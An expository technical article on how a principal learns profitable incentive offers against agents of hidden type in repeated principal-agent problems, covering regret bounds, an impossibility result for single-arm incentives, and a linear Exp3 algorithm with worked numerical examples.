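# Learning Which Incentives Work in Repeated Principal-Agent Problems with Hidden Agent Types

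## The repeated incentive problem and how learning is measured

A principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, cares which action another party, the agent, takes, but the agent chooses according to its own preferences. The principal usually offers a payment for the action it wants, and the agent weighs the payment against those preferences. Shops do this with discounts. *Learning to Incentivize Perfect-Knowledge Agents with Unobserved Rewards* (Dogan, Shen and Aswani, 2023) gives less familiar examples, such as health services that pay patients to keep taking their medicine and conservation programmes that pay landowners to leave forest standing.

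The principal wants to pay just enough to change the agent's behavior. Finding that amount is not hard if the principal knows what agents want. Economic theory has often assumed that it does, or at least that it knows how common each kind of preference is, as Scheid, Tiapkin and colleagues (2024) observe in *Incentivized Learning in Principal-Agent Bandit Games*. Without that knowledge, the principal has to learn by making an offer, seeing what the agent does, and adjusting the offer for the next agent. The question is whether it can do nearly as well as if it had known the best offer from the start.

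### One round of play

Liu, Maiti and colleagues (2025) formalize the problem in *Learning to Incentivize in Repeated Principal-Agent Problems with Adversarial Agent Arrivals*. Each agent picks one of N actions, called arms. The principal gets a reward v_i, between 0 and 1, when an agent picks arm i, and it knows all of these rewards in advance. There are K types of agent, and an agent of type j attaches a value μ_i, also between 0 and 1, to each arm i. The principal never sees an agent's type.

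Each round t then goes like this:

1. An agent of type j_t arrives. At the same time the principal announces an offer π_t, a list of N payments between 0 and 1, one for each arm.
2. The agent looks at the offer and picks an arm.
3. The principal sees which arm the agent picked, collects the reward for that arm and pays the incentive it had promised on it.

If the agent picks arm a, the principal's payoff is U(π, j) = v_a − π_a. Promises on the other arms cost the principal nothing, although they may affect which arm the agent prefers. Liu and colleagues study single-arm incentives, which put money on at most one arm, and general incentives, which may put money on several.

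Under the greedy response, an agent picks the arm with the largest sum of preference and incentive, μ_i + π_i. The agent considers only the current round, so it doesn't hold out for a better offer later. The best-response function gives the arm each type picks under each offer, and a principal may or may not know it. Liu and colleagues prove that without this knowledge, no algorithm can learn in general under greedy response. They also consider agents whose choice probabilities shift only gradually as the incentive changes.

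A payment on arm i changes a greedy agent's choice only if it reaches a threshold, which is the agent's highest preference minus its preference for arm i. For example, if the agent values its favourite arm at 0.8 and arm 1 at 0.2, the threshold for arm 1 is 0.6. A payment exactly at the threshold makes the two arms equally attractive. Liu and colleagues assume, mostly for convenience, that the agent then takes the arm with the payment. Scheid and colleagues allow the agent to choose either arm in a tie and have the principal add a tiny extra amount, which has much the same effect.

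An example with three arms and two types shows most of the difficulty. Let the principal's rewards be v = (1, 0.2, 0). Type A has preferences (0.2, 0, 0.5) and type B has preferences (0.2, 0.8, 0). Without incentives, A picks arm 3, which gives the principal 0, and B picks arm 2, which gives the principal 0.2. The principal would like both to pick arm 1. A's threshold for arm 1 is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, and B's is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

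| Offer on arm 1 | Type A picks | Payoff from A | Type B picks | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | arm 3 | 0 | arm 2 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | arm 1 | 0.7 | arm 2 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | arm 1 | 0.4 | arm 1 | 0.4 |

The cheap offer makes a good profit on A but leaves B on arm 2. The expensive offer gets B to switch, but the principal overpays every A by 0.3. It cannot offer the two types different incentives because it does not know which type it is facing.

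### Hidden type and hidden action

The only thing the principal in this model does not know is the agent's type. Economists call this adverse selection, as when an insurer cannot tell a high-risk customer from a low-risk one. They distinguish it from moral hazard, where the principal does not see what the agent did. An employer can have both problems. In an illustration by Dogan and colleagues, an employee's productivity is the hidden information and the employee's effort is the hidden action.

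Whether the principal can see the agent's action affects what it can pay for. A shop sees which product a customer bought, so it can attach the discount to that product. A clinic can often see whether a patient took the medicine, though not how the patient felt about it. When the principal cannot see the action, it can only pay for results, which are an unreliable guide to actions. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) gives an example in which moderate effort leads to a mediocre result half the time and high effort leads to one a sixth of the time. A principal who sees the mediocre result may suspect moderate effort but cannot be sure. A schedule of payments that depend on results is called a contract. Learning a good contract involves random noise that is absent when learning a good discount, at least with greedy agents.

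### Who arrives, and in what order

The simplest assumption is that the same agent, or at least the same type of agent, returns every round. Dogan and colleagues and Scheid and colleagues both study this case. It makes the principal's problem much easier, because an agent that turns down an offer of 0.3 today will turn it down tomorrow. One refusal therefore rules out that offer and every lower one in all later rounds. Scheid and colleagues make the problem harder in another respect, because their principal must also learn its own average rewards.

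A second assumption is that each agent's type is drawn independently from a fixed distribution that the principal does not know. A refusal is then less informative, since the next agent may be different, but the mix of types is stable, so past frequencies are a reasonable guide to future ones. In *Learning Algorithms for Online Principal-Agent Problems (and Selling Goods Online)*, Conitzer and Garera (2006) studied a principal who faces a new agent each round and observes the agent's action but never the type. They compared three methods experimentally: a standard bandit algorithm, a gradient ascent algorithm for a fixed distribution of types, and a Bayesian method for a principal with prior beliefs about that distribution. They also showed that selling a digital good online is a special case, with the seller as the principal. Ho, Slivkins and Vaughan (2014), in *Adaptive Contract Design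 for Crowdsourcing Markets*, used random arrivals to study pay for online piecework, where the workers' effort is also hidden.

Liu and colleagues allow agent types to arrive in any sequence, rather than assuming that they are drawn from a distribution. Such arrivals are called adversarial, but the assumption is sensible even when no one is hostile to the principal. Everyone can see a discount on a web page, and the people who respond to it this week may have little in common with those who responded last week. Workers on crowdsourcing sites read the same forums and arrive in groups. Liu and colleagues believe that theirs is the first study of a repeated principal-agent problem with adversarial arrivals.

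A guarantee that holds for every sequence of agents, as the adversarial assumption requires, also holds when the agents are identical or drawn at random. Conversely, if every algorithm fails when agents arrive at random, every algorithm also fails when an adversary chooses them.

An arbitrary sequence does not comfortably cover agents who come or stay away because of earlier offers. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, distinguish an oblivious adversary, whose choices do not depend on what the learner does, from one who reacts. They point out that when the adversary reacts, it is unclear what it means to compare the learner's actions with alternatives, since the adversary would have responded differently to those alternatives. A platform faces this problem if its generous offers attract different agents, as seems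 likely for many real platforms.

### Regret against the best fixed offer

Suppose that 1,000 agents arrive, 300 of type A and 700 of type B. A principal who offers 0.3 on arm 1 every time earns 300 × 0.7 + 700 × 0.2 = 350. One who offers 0.6 every time earns 1,000 × 0.4 = 400. No other single-arm offer does better, because anything strictly between 0.3 and 0.6 wins over the same agents as 0.3 but pays them more, and anything over 0.6 pays more than 0.6 without winning over any more agents. The principal who always offers 0.3 therefore earns 50 less than it could have with the best unchanging offer, and this shortfall is called its regret.

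If 600 of the agents are As instead, offering 0.3 earns 420 + 80 = 500, while offering 0.6 still earns 400. The better offer is now 0.3, and a principal who always offers 0.6 has a regret of 100. The two offers earn the same when exactly 400 of the thousand agents are As.

In symbols, with T the number of rounds, the definition of Liu and colleagues is

R_T = max over π of E[ Σ ( U(π, j_t) − U(π_t, j_t) ) ],

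where the sum runs over rounds 1 to T and E is an average over whatever randomness there is in the choices. (Strictly it is a supremum, because with some tie-breaking rules the principal can approach the best offer but never quite make it.) The benchmark π has the advantage of hindsight, since picking it requires knowing how many agents of each type came.

The benchmark must also make the same offer every round. A principal who could see types would pay each A 0.3 and each B 0.6, earning 210 + 280 = 490 in the 300/700 case, compared with 400 for the benchmark. Regret does not count this difference of 90. No stricter benchmark is achievable in general. If each agent is an independent draw with a 30% chance of being an A, no offer has an expected payoff above 0.4, so no principal who cannot see types can expect more than 400. In other sequences, a principal can beat the benchmark. If all the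 As come first and the principal happens to switch from 0.3 to 0.6 at the right moment, it earns the full 490 and its regret is −90. Low regret is therefore about learning the best single offer, which need not be very profitable.

Whether learning happens shows in how regret grows with T. Take the principal who always offers 0.3 to a population that stays at 30% As. It loses 0.05 per round on average. After 1,000 rounds it is 50 behind, and after 100,000 rounds it is 5,000 behind. Regret that grows in proportion to T is linear, and it means that the principal is doing no better per round at the end than at the start. Regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than T, so that the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, calls this vanishing regret. (Hartline divides by the number of rounds before using the word regret;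 Liu and colleagues do not.)

Sublinear regret can grow at different rates, and slower growth is better. If regret is about √T, the average loss after a million rounds is 0.001. If it is about T^(2/3), the average loss is 0.01, ten times as much. Results in this field are usually upper bounds, such as O(√T), which some algorithm achieves up to a constant factor, or lower bounds, such as Ω(√T), which no algorithm can beat by more than a constant factor. A tilde over the O or the Ω means that the bound also omits logarithmic factors.

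The constants in a regret bound matter when T is small. Hartline describes an algorithm called exponential weights, which chooses each option with a probability that rises with the option's past earnings. For payoffs between 0 and 1, k options and a learner who sees after every round what each option would have earned, total regret is at most 2√(T ln k). With two options, this bound is about 53 after 1,000 rounds, no better than the 50 that the principal loses by always offering 0.3. After 100,000 rounds, the bound is about 527, while always offering 0.3 loses 5,000. A good growth rate helps in the long run, but a principal with only a few hundred agents to learn from may get little out of it.

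The way agent types arrive can affect how fast regret grows. Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli (2026), in *Regret Minimization in Single-Dimensional Contract-Design with Binary Actions*, study a problem with hidden effort in which a type is the agent's cost per unit of effort. The best possible regret grows as T^(2/3) with adversarial types and as √T, up to logarithms, with one fixed hidden type. Their T^(2/3) lower bound already holds when types are drawn at random from a distribution, so in their setting a stable mix of agents does not give the improvement that meeting the same agent repeatedly does.

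Hartline also proves that, with adversarial arrivals, any deterministic learner has constant regret per round in the worst case. Suppose, in the example, that someone who knows the principal's rule sends a B whenever the rule is about to offer 0.3 and an A whenever it is about to offer 0.6. The principal collects 0.2 or 0.4 each time. Whatever the split between the two, one of the fixed offers would have earned at least 0.12 more per round, even if the principal knows both types' preferences perfectly. The whole sequence can be chosen before the game starts, because a deterministic rule can be simulated in advance. The principal can avoid this by randomising, so that nobody can predict the actual offers when choosing the arrivals.

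### Learning from one offer at a time

Exponential weights requires seeing what every option would have earned. A principal sees only the response to the offer it made, so it faces a bandit problem. The name comes from a gambler choosing among slot machines, who finds out only what the chosen machine pays. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi trace the subject back to a 1933 paper on clinical trials, where a doctor has to choose a treatment for the next patient and doesn't learn how the other treatments would have worked. All bandit problems involve a tradeoff between exploiting the option that has done best so far and exploring options that might do better.

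Bandit vocabulary can mislead here because the learner pulls the arms in an ordinary bandit problem, whereas in the incentive problem the principal picks the offer and the agent picks the arm. For the principal, the offers correspond to the arms of an ordinary bandit.

Suppose the principal in the example always offers 0.6. Every agent takes arm 1, and the principal earns 0.4 per round. This is the best it can do if 30% of agents are type A, but 0.1 per round less than it could earn if 60% are. The principal doesn't know the proportion in advance, and its records look the same in both cases, so it can only find out by making a different offer. An offer of 0.3 separates the types, because type A agents take arm 1 and type B agents take arm 2. Each trial of 0.3 lowers the principal's payoff by 0.05 on average if 30% of agents are type A, but exploring loses nothing if 60% are, because 0.3 is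 then also the more profitable offer.

What the principal learns also depends on what it already knows. If it knows the preferences of both types, then it can infer that an agent who takes arm 1 at 0.3 is an A, and that an offer of 0.6 would have earned 0.4 from the same agent. A principal who does not know the preferences learns much less from a refusal at 0.3. It can conclude that this agent's threshold is higher than 0.3, but not whether it is 0.31 or 0.6. Seeing only the chosen arm is called action feedback. Under type feedback, the principal also sees the agent's type after each round. If it also knew how each type responds, it could calculate the payoff of every possible offer, as Hartline's learner can.

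The extra regret from having to explore grows with the number of options. For k options with bandit feedback in the adversarial setting, *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) gives a regret bound of order √(kT log k). This is larger by a factor of roughly √k than the bound for a learner who sees the reward of every option. The difference is small for two offers, but the principal can offer any amount between 0 and 1 on each arm, so k is infinite and the bound is no use.

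If the principal tries only a grid of amounts, say every multiple of 0.01, the best amount on the grid may be much worse than the best amount overall when agents are greedy. With 30% As, an offer of 0.60 on arm 1 earns 0.4 per round. An offer of 0.59 earns 0.41 from each A but only 0.2 from each B, an average of 0.263. Offering 0.01 less than B's threshold therefore reduces the principal's income by about a third, whereas offering 0.01 more reduces it by only 0.01 per round.

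## Why learning can fail when responses are unknown

Liu and colleagues prove in Theorem 2.1 that if agents are greedy, incentives are single-arm and the principal does not know the best-response function, then for any algorithm the principal uses, there is a problem with only two types and three arms on which regret grows in proportion to T. Regret can never grow faster than that, because payoffs per round are bounded. The theorem applies even if the principal estimates the threshold as closely as possible and then pays slightly more than the estimate, a plan that might seem safe because offering slightly too much usually loses far less than offering slightly too little.

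### A problem with one good offer

The principal's rewards are v = (1, 0.5, 0). Type A has preferences (0.2, 0, 0.2 + D) and type B has preferences (0.2, 0.2 + D, 0), where D is between 0.7 and 0.71. Each arriving agent is type A with probability 0.4 and type B with probability 0.6.

Without incentives, A takes arm 3, which is worth nothing to the principal, and B takes arm 2, which is worth 0.5. Both types have the same threshold for arm 1, (0.2 + D) − 0.2 = D, so an offer of exactly D leaves every agent indifferent. When indifferent, A takes arm 1 and B takes arm 2. Both choices follow from one shared rule, which is to prefer arm 2 to arm 1 and arm 1 to arm 3 in a tie, so they satisfy the model's requirement that all types break ties consistently.

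| Offer on arm 1 | Type A picks | Payoff from A | Type B picks | Payoff from B | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| less than D | arm 3 | 0 | arm 2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| exactly D | arm 1 | 1 − D | arm 2 | 0.5 | 0.7 − 0.4D |
| x, more than D | arm 1 | 1 − x | arm 1 | 1 − x | 1 − x |

An offer of exactly D earns 0.42 per round if D is 0.7 and 0.416 if D is 0.71, and every other offer earns at most 0.3. A higher offer earns less than 1 − D, which is at most 0.3. Paying for arm 2 or arm 3 doesn't help, because moving an agent to one of those arms takes a payment of at least 0.9, which is more than either arm is worth. A smaller payment only rewards agents who were going there anyway.

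Offering nothing earns 0.3 per round, and only an offer of exactly D earns more. A principal who never offers exactly D can therefore do no better than offering nothing. It loses at least 0.116 per round, over a quarter of what it could have earned, which adds up to at least 1,160 over 10,000 rounds.

Paying slightly too much fails because the principal wants only type A on arm 1. At a price of D, moving an A from arm 3 to arm 1 raises the principal's payoff from 0 to 1 − D, about 0.3, while moving a B from arm 2 to arm 1 lowers it from 0.5 to about 0.3. If the principal pays any less than D, the As stay on arm 3, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.4 × (1 − D) per round. If it pays any more, the Bs also move to arm 1, and the expected loss is at least 0.6 × (D − 0.5) per round. When D is 0.7, both expressions equal 0.12.

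### Why no algorithm finds it

Suppose first that the algorithm is deterministic, meaning that the past offers and choices determine the next offer. The first offer is then the same in every run. The agent picks one of three arms, so the second offer can take at most three values, the third at most nine, and so on. Over T rounds, the algorithm can produce at most 1 + 3 + 9 + … + 3^(T−1) different offers, which is a finite number. Changing D cannot add to these offers, because D affects them only through the agents' choices, and the count already covers every possible sequence of choices.

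Suppose that D is drawn uniformly at random between 0.7 and 0.71 after the principal has settled on its rule. The probability that D falls on any finite list of numbers is zero, so with probability one the principal never offers exactly D. Each agent's type is also drawn independently, so the history doesn't help the principal guess whether the next agent is an A or a B. Its expected payoff is therefore at most 0.3 in every round. The best fixed offer earns at least 0.416 per round, so regret is at least 0.116T.

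In their appendix, Liu and colleagues get a smaller count of the offers by including only sequences of choices that are consistent with one another. For example, if an A turns down 0.705, no A can accept 0.703. Their list of consistency conditions contains some misprints, including reversed inequalities, but the theorem does not depend on this list because the cruder count is already finite.

The same D can make a rule fail for any number of rounds. Even a rule that runs forever produces at most a countable list of offers, and a random D has probability zero of being on that list. So for almost every D, the principal's expected shortfall is at least 0.116 in every round.

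Randomising does not let the principal avoid this regret, though it can help against an adversary who predicts the principal's offers. Liu and colleagues show this with Yao's principle. A principal who randomises could toss all its coins before the first round and then follow a deterministic rule, so a randomised algorithm is a lottery over deterministic ones. Every deterministic rule has regret of at least 0.116T when averaged over D, so any lottery over these rules does too. There must then be some D for which the randomising principal's expected regret is at least 0.116T.

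Almost every value of D works for this argument. A principal could offer 0.705 with high probability and would then do well if D were 0.705, but it can give only countably many values a positive probability. If it instead spreads its offers evenly over the whole range, it has zero probability of offering any particular D.

### What the failure depends on

Learning can fail even when the order of arrivals is not adversarial. Liu and colleagues prove the theorem in a paper on adversarial arrivals, but the agents in their proof are independent draws from a fixed distribution, so the result holds in both settings.

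Learning can fail even if the algorithm finds out after each round whether it faced an A or a B. The proof allows for this information, which makes the algorithm's list of possible offers longer but still finite. Learning can still fail if the principal also knows its rewards, the proportions of the two types, every preference except the exact value of D, and that D lies between 0.7 and 0.71.

The principal can learn D to any accuracy without profiting from it. With binary search, it offers the middle of the range that could contain D and keeps the half that fits the responses. After 100 halvings, it knows D to within 10^(−32), yet every offer it has made lost at least 0.116 compared with D, and so will the next one. Binary search would be enough if every agent were type A, because overpaying slightly would cost little, but type B agents make even a slight overpayment expensive.

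Liu and colleagues prove that learning can fail with three arms. They don't discuss the two-arm case, but learning is always possible there. With two arms, every agent who moves to the better arm comes from the other one, so each move is worth the same to the principal, who would never pay more for it than the difference between the two rewards. Suppose the principal raises the best fixed offer on the better arm by a small amount ε. Agents who already chose that arm cost ε more. Any agent who now switches to it leaves the principal at most ε worse off, because the old offer was no more than the difference in rewards. Overpaying by ε therefore costs at most ε per round for every sequence of agents, and an ordinary bandit algorithm on a fine grid of offers has regret of roughly T^(2/3), the same rate as in the two-action problem of Poiani and colleagues.

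With a third arm, the types' alternatives can differ in value, so that the principal wants to attract one type and not the other. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025) find a similar jump in difficulty for a different reason in *Contextual Search in Principal-Agent Games*. Their principal shares a fraction of its reward with the agent, and the conditions attached to each action change from round to round. With two actions, the best possible regret grows only very slowly, as log log T. With three, it grows at least as fast as T^(1/4), because an adversary can include a known, profitable action that hides how the agent ranks the other two.

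### How narrow the target must be

How agents break the tie at D matters. For their single-arm algorithm for greedy agents, Liu and colleagues assume that an indifferent agent takes the arm with the payment. If agents did that here, an offer of exactly D would attract both types and earn 1 − D. No offer would then earn more than 0.3, and the principal would have nothing to learn. The theorem does not depend on the tie, but without it, defeating every algorithm requires an extremely narrow target.

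Suppose type B's preference for arm 2 is 0.2 + D + w instead of 0.2 + D, where w is small and positive. The threshold for arm 1 is then D for type A and D + w for type B. Any offer between these thresholds moves type A agents to arm 1 without changing what type B agents choose, so the single good offer becomes an interval of width w. Liu and colleagues do not make this calculation.

Binary search finds a window of any ordinary width quickly. The principal offers the middle of its range on arm 1 and repeats the offer until an agent takes arm 1 or arm 3. If the agent takes arm 3, the offer was below D, and if it takes arm 1, the offer was at least D. The principal can ignore agents who take arm 2, since they are Bs. Since 40% of agents are As, each halving of the range takes at most 2.5 rounds on average. When the range is narrower than w, its upper end must lie in the window. If w is one millionth,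 the search takes 14 halvings, or about 35 rounds. The principal loses less than 5 on the search, compared with at least 1,160 over 10,000 rounds in the original problem.

For every algorithm to fail over T rounds, w has to shrink as T grows. From each response, even a principal who sees the labels learns only whether the agent took arm 1. For any given order of arrivals, there are therefore fewer than 2^T different offers that its algorithm could make in T rounds, and each is good only if D lies in a particular interval of length w. If w is 0.005 × 2^(−T), a random D falls outside all of these intervals with probability at least one half, and the principal's expected loss is at least 0.058T. For 100 rounds, w is about 4 × 10^(−33). For 10,000 rounds, w has about 3,000 zeros after the decimal point before its first nonzero digit.

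The theorem therefore holds even without ties, as long as the problem may depend on T. But real people's preferences are not that precise, and real payments cannot be. If D were a whole number of billionths, binary search would identify it exactly after 24 halvings, or about 60 rounds. A principal who can pay only in whole cents, and whose benchmark is also limited to whole cents, faces an ordinary bandit problem with a finite number of offers.

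Such extreme precision is needed only to make every possible algorithm fail, and simpler algorithms fail on much wider windows. A principal who tries only multiples of 0.001 will miss about nine out of ten windows of width 0.0001. When it misses, it loses at least 0.116 per round while it keeps to that grid.

Binary search also relies on type A agents continuing to arrive and on the principal being able to tell from a miss which way to move. An adversary who controlled the order of arrivals could keep type A agents away for long stretches. In *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types*, Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues (2026) construct games in which every miss looks the same, so misses cannot guide a binary search.

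Liu and colleagues write that it "defies intuition" for a tiny change in an incentive to change an agent's decision so drastically, which is partly why they also study agents who respond gradually.

### Payments on several arms

Theorem 2.1 covers only single-arm incentives. Liu and colleagues say more broadly in their abstract that the problem becomes intractable without prior knowledge of how agents behave, but their summary table has no entry for general incentives with unknown greedy agents. The restriction to single-arm incentives matters a great deal in their example, as a calculation not in their paper shows.

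Suppose D is 0.7 and the principal offers 0.71 on arm 1 and 0.02 on arm 2 at the same time. A type A agent gets 0.2 + 0.71 = 0.91 from arm 1 and 0.9 from arm 3, so it takes arm 1. A type B agent gets 0.91 from arm 1 and 0.9 + 0.02 = 0.92 from arm 2, so it stays on arm 2. The principal earns 0.29 from each type A agent and 0.48 from each type B agent, an average of 0.404. The best possible offer, even among general incentives, earns 0.42, so the principal loses 0.016 per round. A principal limited to one arm would lose at least 0.12.

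This offer works for every D between 0.7 and 0.71, so the principal can use it without learning anything. It can do better by learning. Once binary search has narrowed the range for D to a width of ε, the principal can offer the upper end of the range on arm 1 and ε on arm 2, so it loses at most ε per round. The payment on arm 2 goes to agents who would have taken that arm if there were no payments, and it stops them from switching to arm 1 for the overpayment.

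The same idea applies well beyond this example. Zhu, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Online Contract Design*, prove a version of it for payments that depend on random outcomes. They do not discuss directly observed arms, but such an arm can be treated as an outcome that follows with certainty from the agent's choice. The principal's margin on an arm is the arm's reward minus the payment promised for it. The principal can raise every payment by the same fraction of that arm's margin, say 4%, so that more profitable arms get larger raises.

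Some agents may switch arms as a result. An agent who switches from arm a to arm b did not prefer b before the raise and does not prefer a after it, so the raise on b must be at least as large as the raise on a. Each raise is 4% of the principal's margin on that arm, so the margin on b was also at least as large as the margin on a, and the switch does not hurt the principal. The principal loses only the raise. In the example, the best offer of (0.7, 0, 0) becomes (0.712, 0.02, 0), which earns 0.4032 per round, exactly 96% of 0.42.

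Economists and computer scientists have used the same device in pricing. *Simple and Nearly Optimal Multi-Item Auctions (2012)* includes a lemma, attributed to Nisan, about a seller who discounts every bundle of goods by nearly the same percentage. This takes more money off expensive bundles, so a buyer who switches bundles will not switch to a much cheaper one, and the seller keeps almost all of its revenue.

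A principal limited to single-arm incentives cannot do this. Starting from an offer of D on arm 1, it would have to raise the payments on both arms, but it may pay on only one.

General incentives also make learning possible in principle when agents are greedy and the principal does not know how they respond. Zhu and colleagues prove that regret is sublinear when types arrive at random and the principal may pay any amount on any outcome. With three arms treated as outcomes, their bound grows roughly as T^(6/7). Later work does not seem to have settled whether learning is possible when arrivals are adversarial. Feng and colleagues consider only linear contracts, which pay the agent a fixed share of the principal's reward.

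The argument about margins holds for each agent separately, so it should carry over to adversarial arrivals, though neither Liu and colleagues nor Zhu and colleagues extend it this way. Suppose the principal uses only payments that are multiples of a small number δ. The point on this grid nearest to the best offer may be a bad choice, as the problem with D shows, but one slightly further away is nearly as good. The principal can find it by moving the best offer a fraction √δ of the way towards the rewards v, then rounding each payment to the grid. Rounding may cause an agent to switch to an arm with a smaller margin, but only by at most 2√δ. In total, some offer on the grid earns within 4√δ per round of the best offer for any sequence of agents.

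The principal can then run an adversarial bandit algorithm on the finite grid. A finer grid contains an offer closer to the best one but leaves the algorithm more offers to explore. With three arms, the best compromise gives regret of about T^(7/8). This is sublinear, so the linear regret in Theorem 2.1 does depend on the restriction to one arm. But learning at this rate is very slow. Even without its constants, the bound on the average loss after a million rounds is about 0.18 per round, while a principal who paid nobody in the problem with D would lose only 0.12 per round.

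## Guarantees when the principal knows how each type responds

In the last section's problem, a principal who knew D could offer D on arm 1 in every round and have no regret, because no other single-arm offer earns more from either type.

A principal who knows how each type responds usually still has to learn how often each type appears. In the earlier example with rewards (1, 0.2, 0), offering 0.3 on arm 1 is better when more than 40% of agents are type A, and offering 0.6 is better when fewer are.

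Liu and colleagues assume the principal knows the best-response function. For greedy agents, this means knowing each type's N preferences and how that type breaks ties. The principal still does not know which type it faces in any round or how common the types are.

For single-arm incentives, their Theorem 3.1 gives an algorithm with regret of order min(√(KT log N), K√T), up to logarithmic factors, for every sequence of agents. The algorithm cuts the infinite set of offers down to a short list, describes each offer by what it earns the principal from each type, and then runs a bandit algorithm that uses those descriptions.

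### The offers worth considering

A principal considering a payment of x on arm i could lower it to the highest threshold for arm i that is no more than x. Every type that would have taken arm i for x still takes it, and every other type still chooses its favourite arm, so the principal pays less for the same choices. If x is below every type's threshold, nobody takes arm i, and the offer has the same effect as offering nothing.

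For any single-arm offer, some threshold offer earns at least as much from every type, and therefore over any sequence of agents. With K types and N arms, there are at most KN thresholds. In the example, these thresholds produce five different offers.

| Offer | Type A picks | Type B picks | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | arm 3 | arm 2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 on arm 1 | arm 1 | arm 2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
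| 0.6 on arm 1 | arm 1 | arm 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 on arm 2 | arm 2 | arm 2 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| 0.8 on arm 3 | arm 3 | arm 3 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

A further step removes the bottom two offers, which are obviously bad. An agent who turns down the payment goes to its favourite arm, whichever arm the payment was on. Two offers that attract the same types therefore differ only in the principal's margin on those types, and the principal can drop the one with the smaller margin. Here, the last three offers attract both types, with margins of 0.4, −0.3 and −0.8, so the principal keeps only one of these, 0.6 on arm 1.

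K types can form 2^K groups, so at most 2^K offers remain, plus the offer of nothing, regardless of the number of arms. For example, a shop with 10,000 products and five types of customer has up to 50,000 thresholds but needs to consider at most 33 offers.

If some indifferent agents do not take the arm with the payment, Liu and colleagues add a copy of each threshold offer with the payment raised by at most 1/(2T). This roughly doubles the number of threshold offers and costs the principal at most 1 in total over T rounds. The final list has about min(2KN, 2^K) offers.

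### Describing an offer by its payoffs

The principal could now treat each offer on the list as an arm of an ordinary adversarial bandit. Liu and colleagues point out that this gives regret of order √(min(KN, 2^K) T). But an ordinary bandit algorithm treats the offers as unrelated and has to try each one many times, even though the principal can calculate how much each offer would earn from each type.

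Liu and colleagues instead write each offer as a vector z that lists the principal's payoff from each type. In the example, the three surviving offers become (0, 0.2), (0.7, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.4). The hidden type is also written as a vector y, which is (1, 0) if an A arrives and (0, 1) if a B arrives. The principal's payoff is then z₁y₁ + z₂y₂, which equals the entry of z for the type that arrived.

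These vectors add up over rounds. If 300 agents of type A and 700 of type B arrive, the hidden vectors sum to (300, 700). The principal needs only this sum, which has one entry for each of the K types, to compare all the offers. The method requires only that the payoff be linear in y, which it is, even though it is not linear in the payment because it jumps whenever the payment crosses a threshold.

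The idea goes back to *Optimal Rates and Efficient Algorithms for Online Bayesian Persuasion* (Bernasconi, Celli and colleagues, 2023), which studies a sender choosing what information to reveal to receivers of unknown types. If an adversary can choose among only D loss functions, a learner can represent each decision by its D possible losses, however large or complicated the set of decisions is. The paper's general bound is 16D^(3/2)√(T log T), which improved the best known growth rate for the persuasion problem from T^(4/5) to √T, up to logarithms. The paper also applies the method to security games, and *Nearly-Optimal Bandit Learning in Stackelberg Games with Side Information* (Balcan, Bernasconi and colleagues, 2025) extends it to games whose circumstances change from round to round.

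### Exp3 and its linear version

After this step, the principal faces an adversarial linear bandit problem. It picks a vector z from a known list, an adversary picks a hidden vector y, and the principal sees only the resulting payoff. Liu and colleagues use a version of Exp3, an algorithm that adapts exponential weights to a learner who sees only part of the outcome.

Under exponential weights, the principal makes each offer with probability proportional to exp(η × the offer's total past payoff). A larger learning rate η makes the principal shift faster towards offers that have done well. A principal who sees only one payoff per round does not know these totals, so it estimates them. In ordinary Exp3, as the lecture slides *Adversarial bandits* describe, the principal divides the payoff it saw by the probability of the offer it made, and records zero for every other offer. For example, if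 the principal makes an offer with probability 0.1 and earns 0.5, it records 5. In the nine rounds out of ten, on average, when it makes a different offer, it records 0 for this one, so the average record equals the true payoff of 0.5.

The linear version estimates the hidden vector y instead, and then calculates from this estimate what every offer would have earned. If the principal made the offer z and earned u, the estimate is

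ŷ = Q⁻¹ z u, where Q = Σ P(z) z zᵀ.

The sum runs over the offers on the list, and P(z) is the probability of making offer z. Any single estimate may be far off, but the estimates are right on average. The payoff u equals zᵀy, so z u equals z zᵀ y, which averages to Qy over the principal's random choice of offer. Multiplying by Q⁻¹ gives y.

In the example, the payoff from offering nothing equals 0.7 times the payoff from offering 0.6, minus 0.4 times the payoff from offering 0.3, for either type of agent. For type A, this is 0.28 − 0.28 = 0, and for type B, it is 0.28 − 0.08 = 0.2. The principal can therefore learn how well offering nothing would do without ever trying it.

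Suppose the principal offers 0.3 or 0.6 with equal probability in some round. The table gives the estimated payoffs for each possible case.

| What happens | Estimate for nothing | Estimate for 0.3 | Estimate for 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| offers 0.3, agent takes arm 1 | −0.56 | 1.4 | 0 |
| offers 0.3, agent takes arm 2 | −0.16 | 0.4 | 0 |
| offers 0.6, agent takes arm 1 | 0.56 | 0 | 0.8 |

If an A arrives, the first and third rows are equally likely, and the estimates average to 0, 0.7 and 0.4, which are the true payoffs. If a B arrives, the second and third rows are equally likely, and the estimates average to 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4, which are also the true payoffs. After each round, the principal multiplies the weight of each offer by exp(η × that offer's estimate). With η = 0.0135, a suitable value for 1,000 rounds, when an agent accepts 0.3, the weight of that offer rises by 1.9% and the weight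 of offering nothing falls by 0.8%.

The −0.56 in the table shows that an estimate can be negative even when the true payoff never is, which does not happen in ordinary Exp3 with payoffs between 0 and 1. The blog post *Bandit theory part II* (2016) links these negative estimates to the need for extra exploration. In *Bandit Algorithms*, Lattimore and Szepesvári have the learner ignore the weights with a small probability γ and draw from a fixed exploration distribution instead. They note that the linear version needs this step, although ordinary Exp3 does not. For the three vectors here, a suitable exploration distribution puts equal probability on 0.3 and 0.6. Over 1,000 rounds, γ is about 0.027, so the principal explores in about 27 of them.

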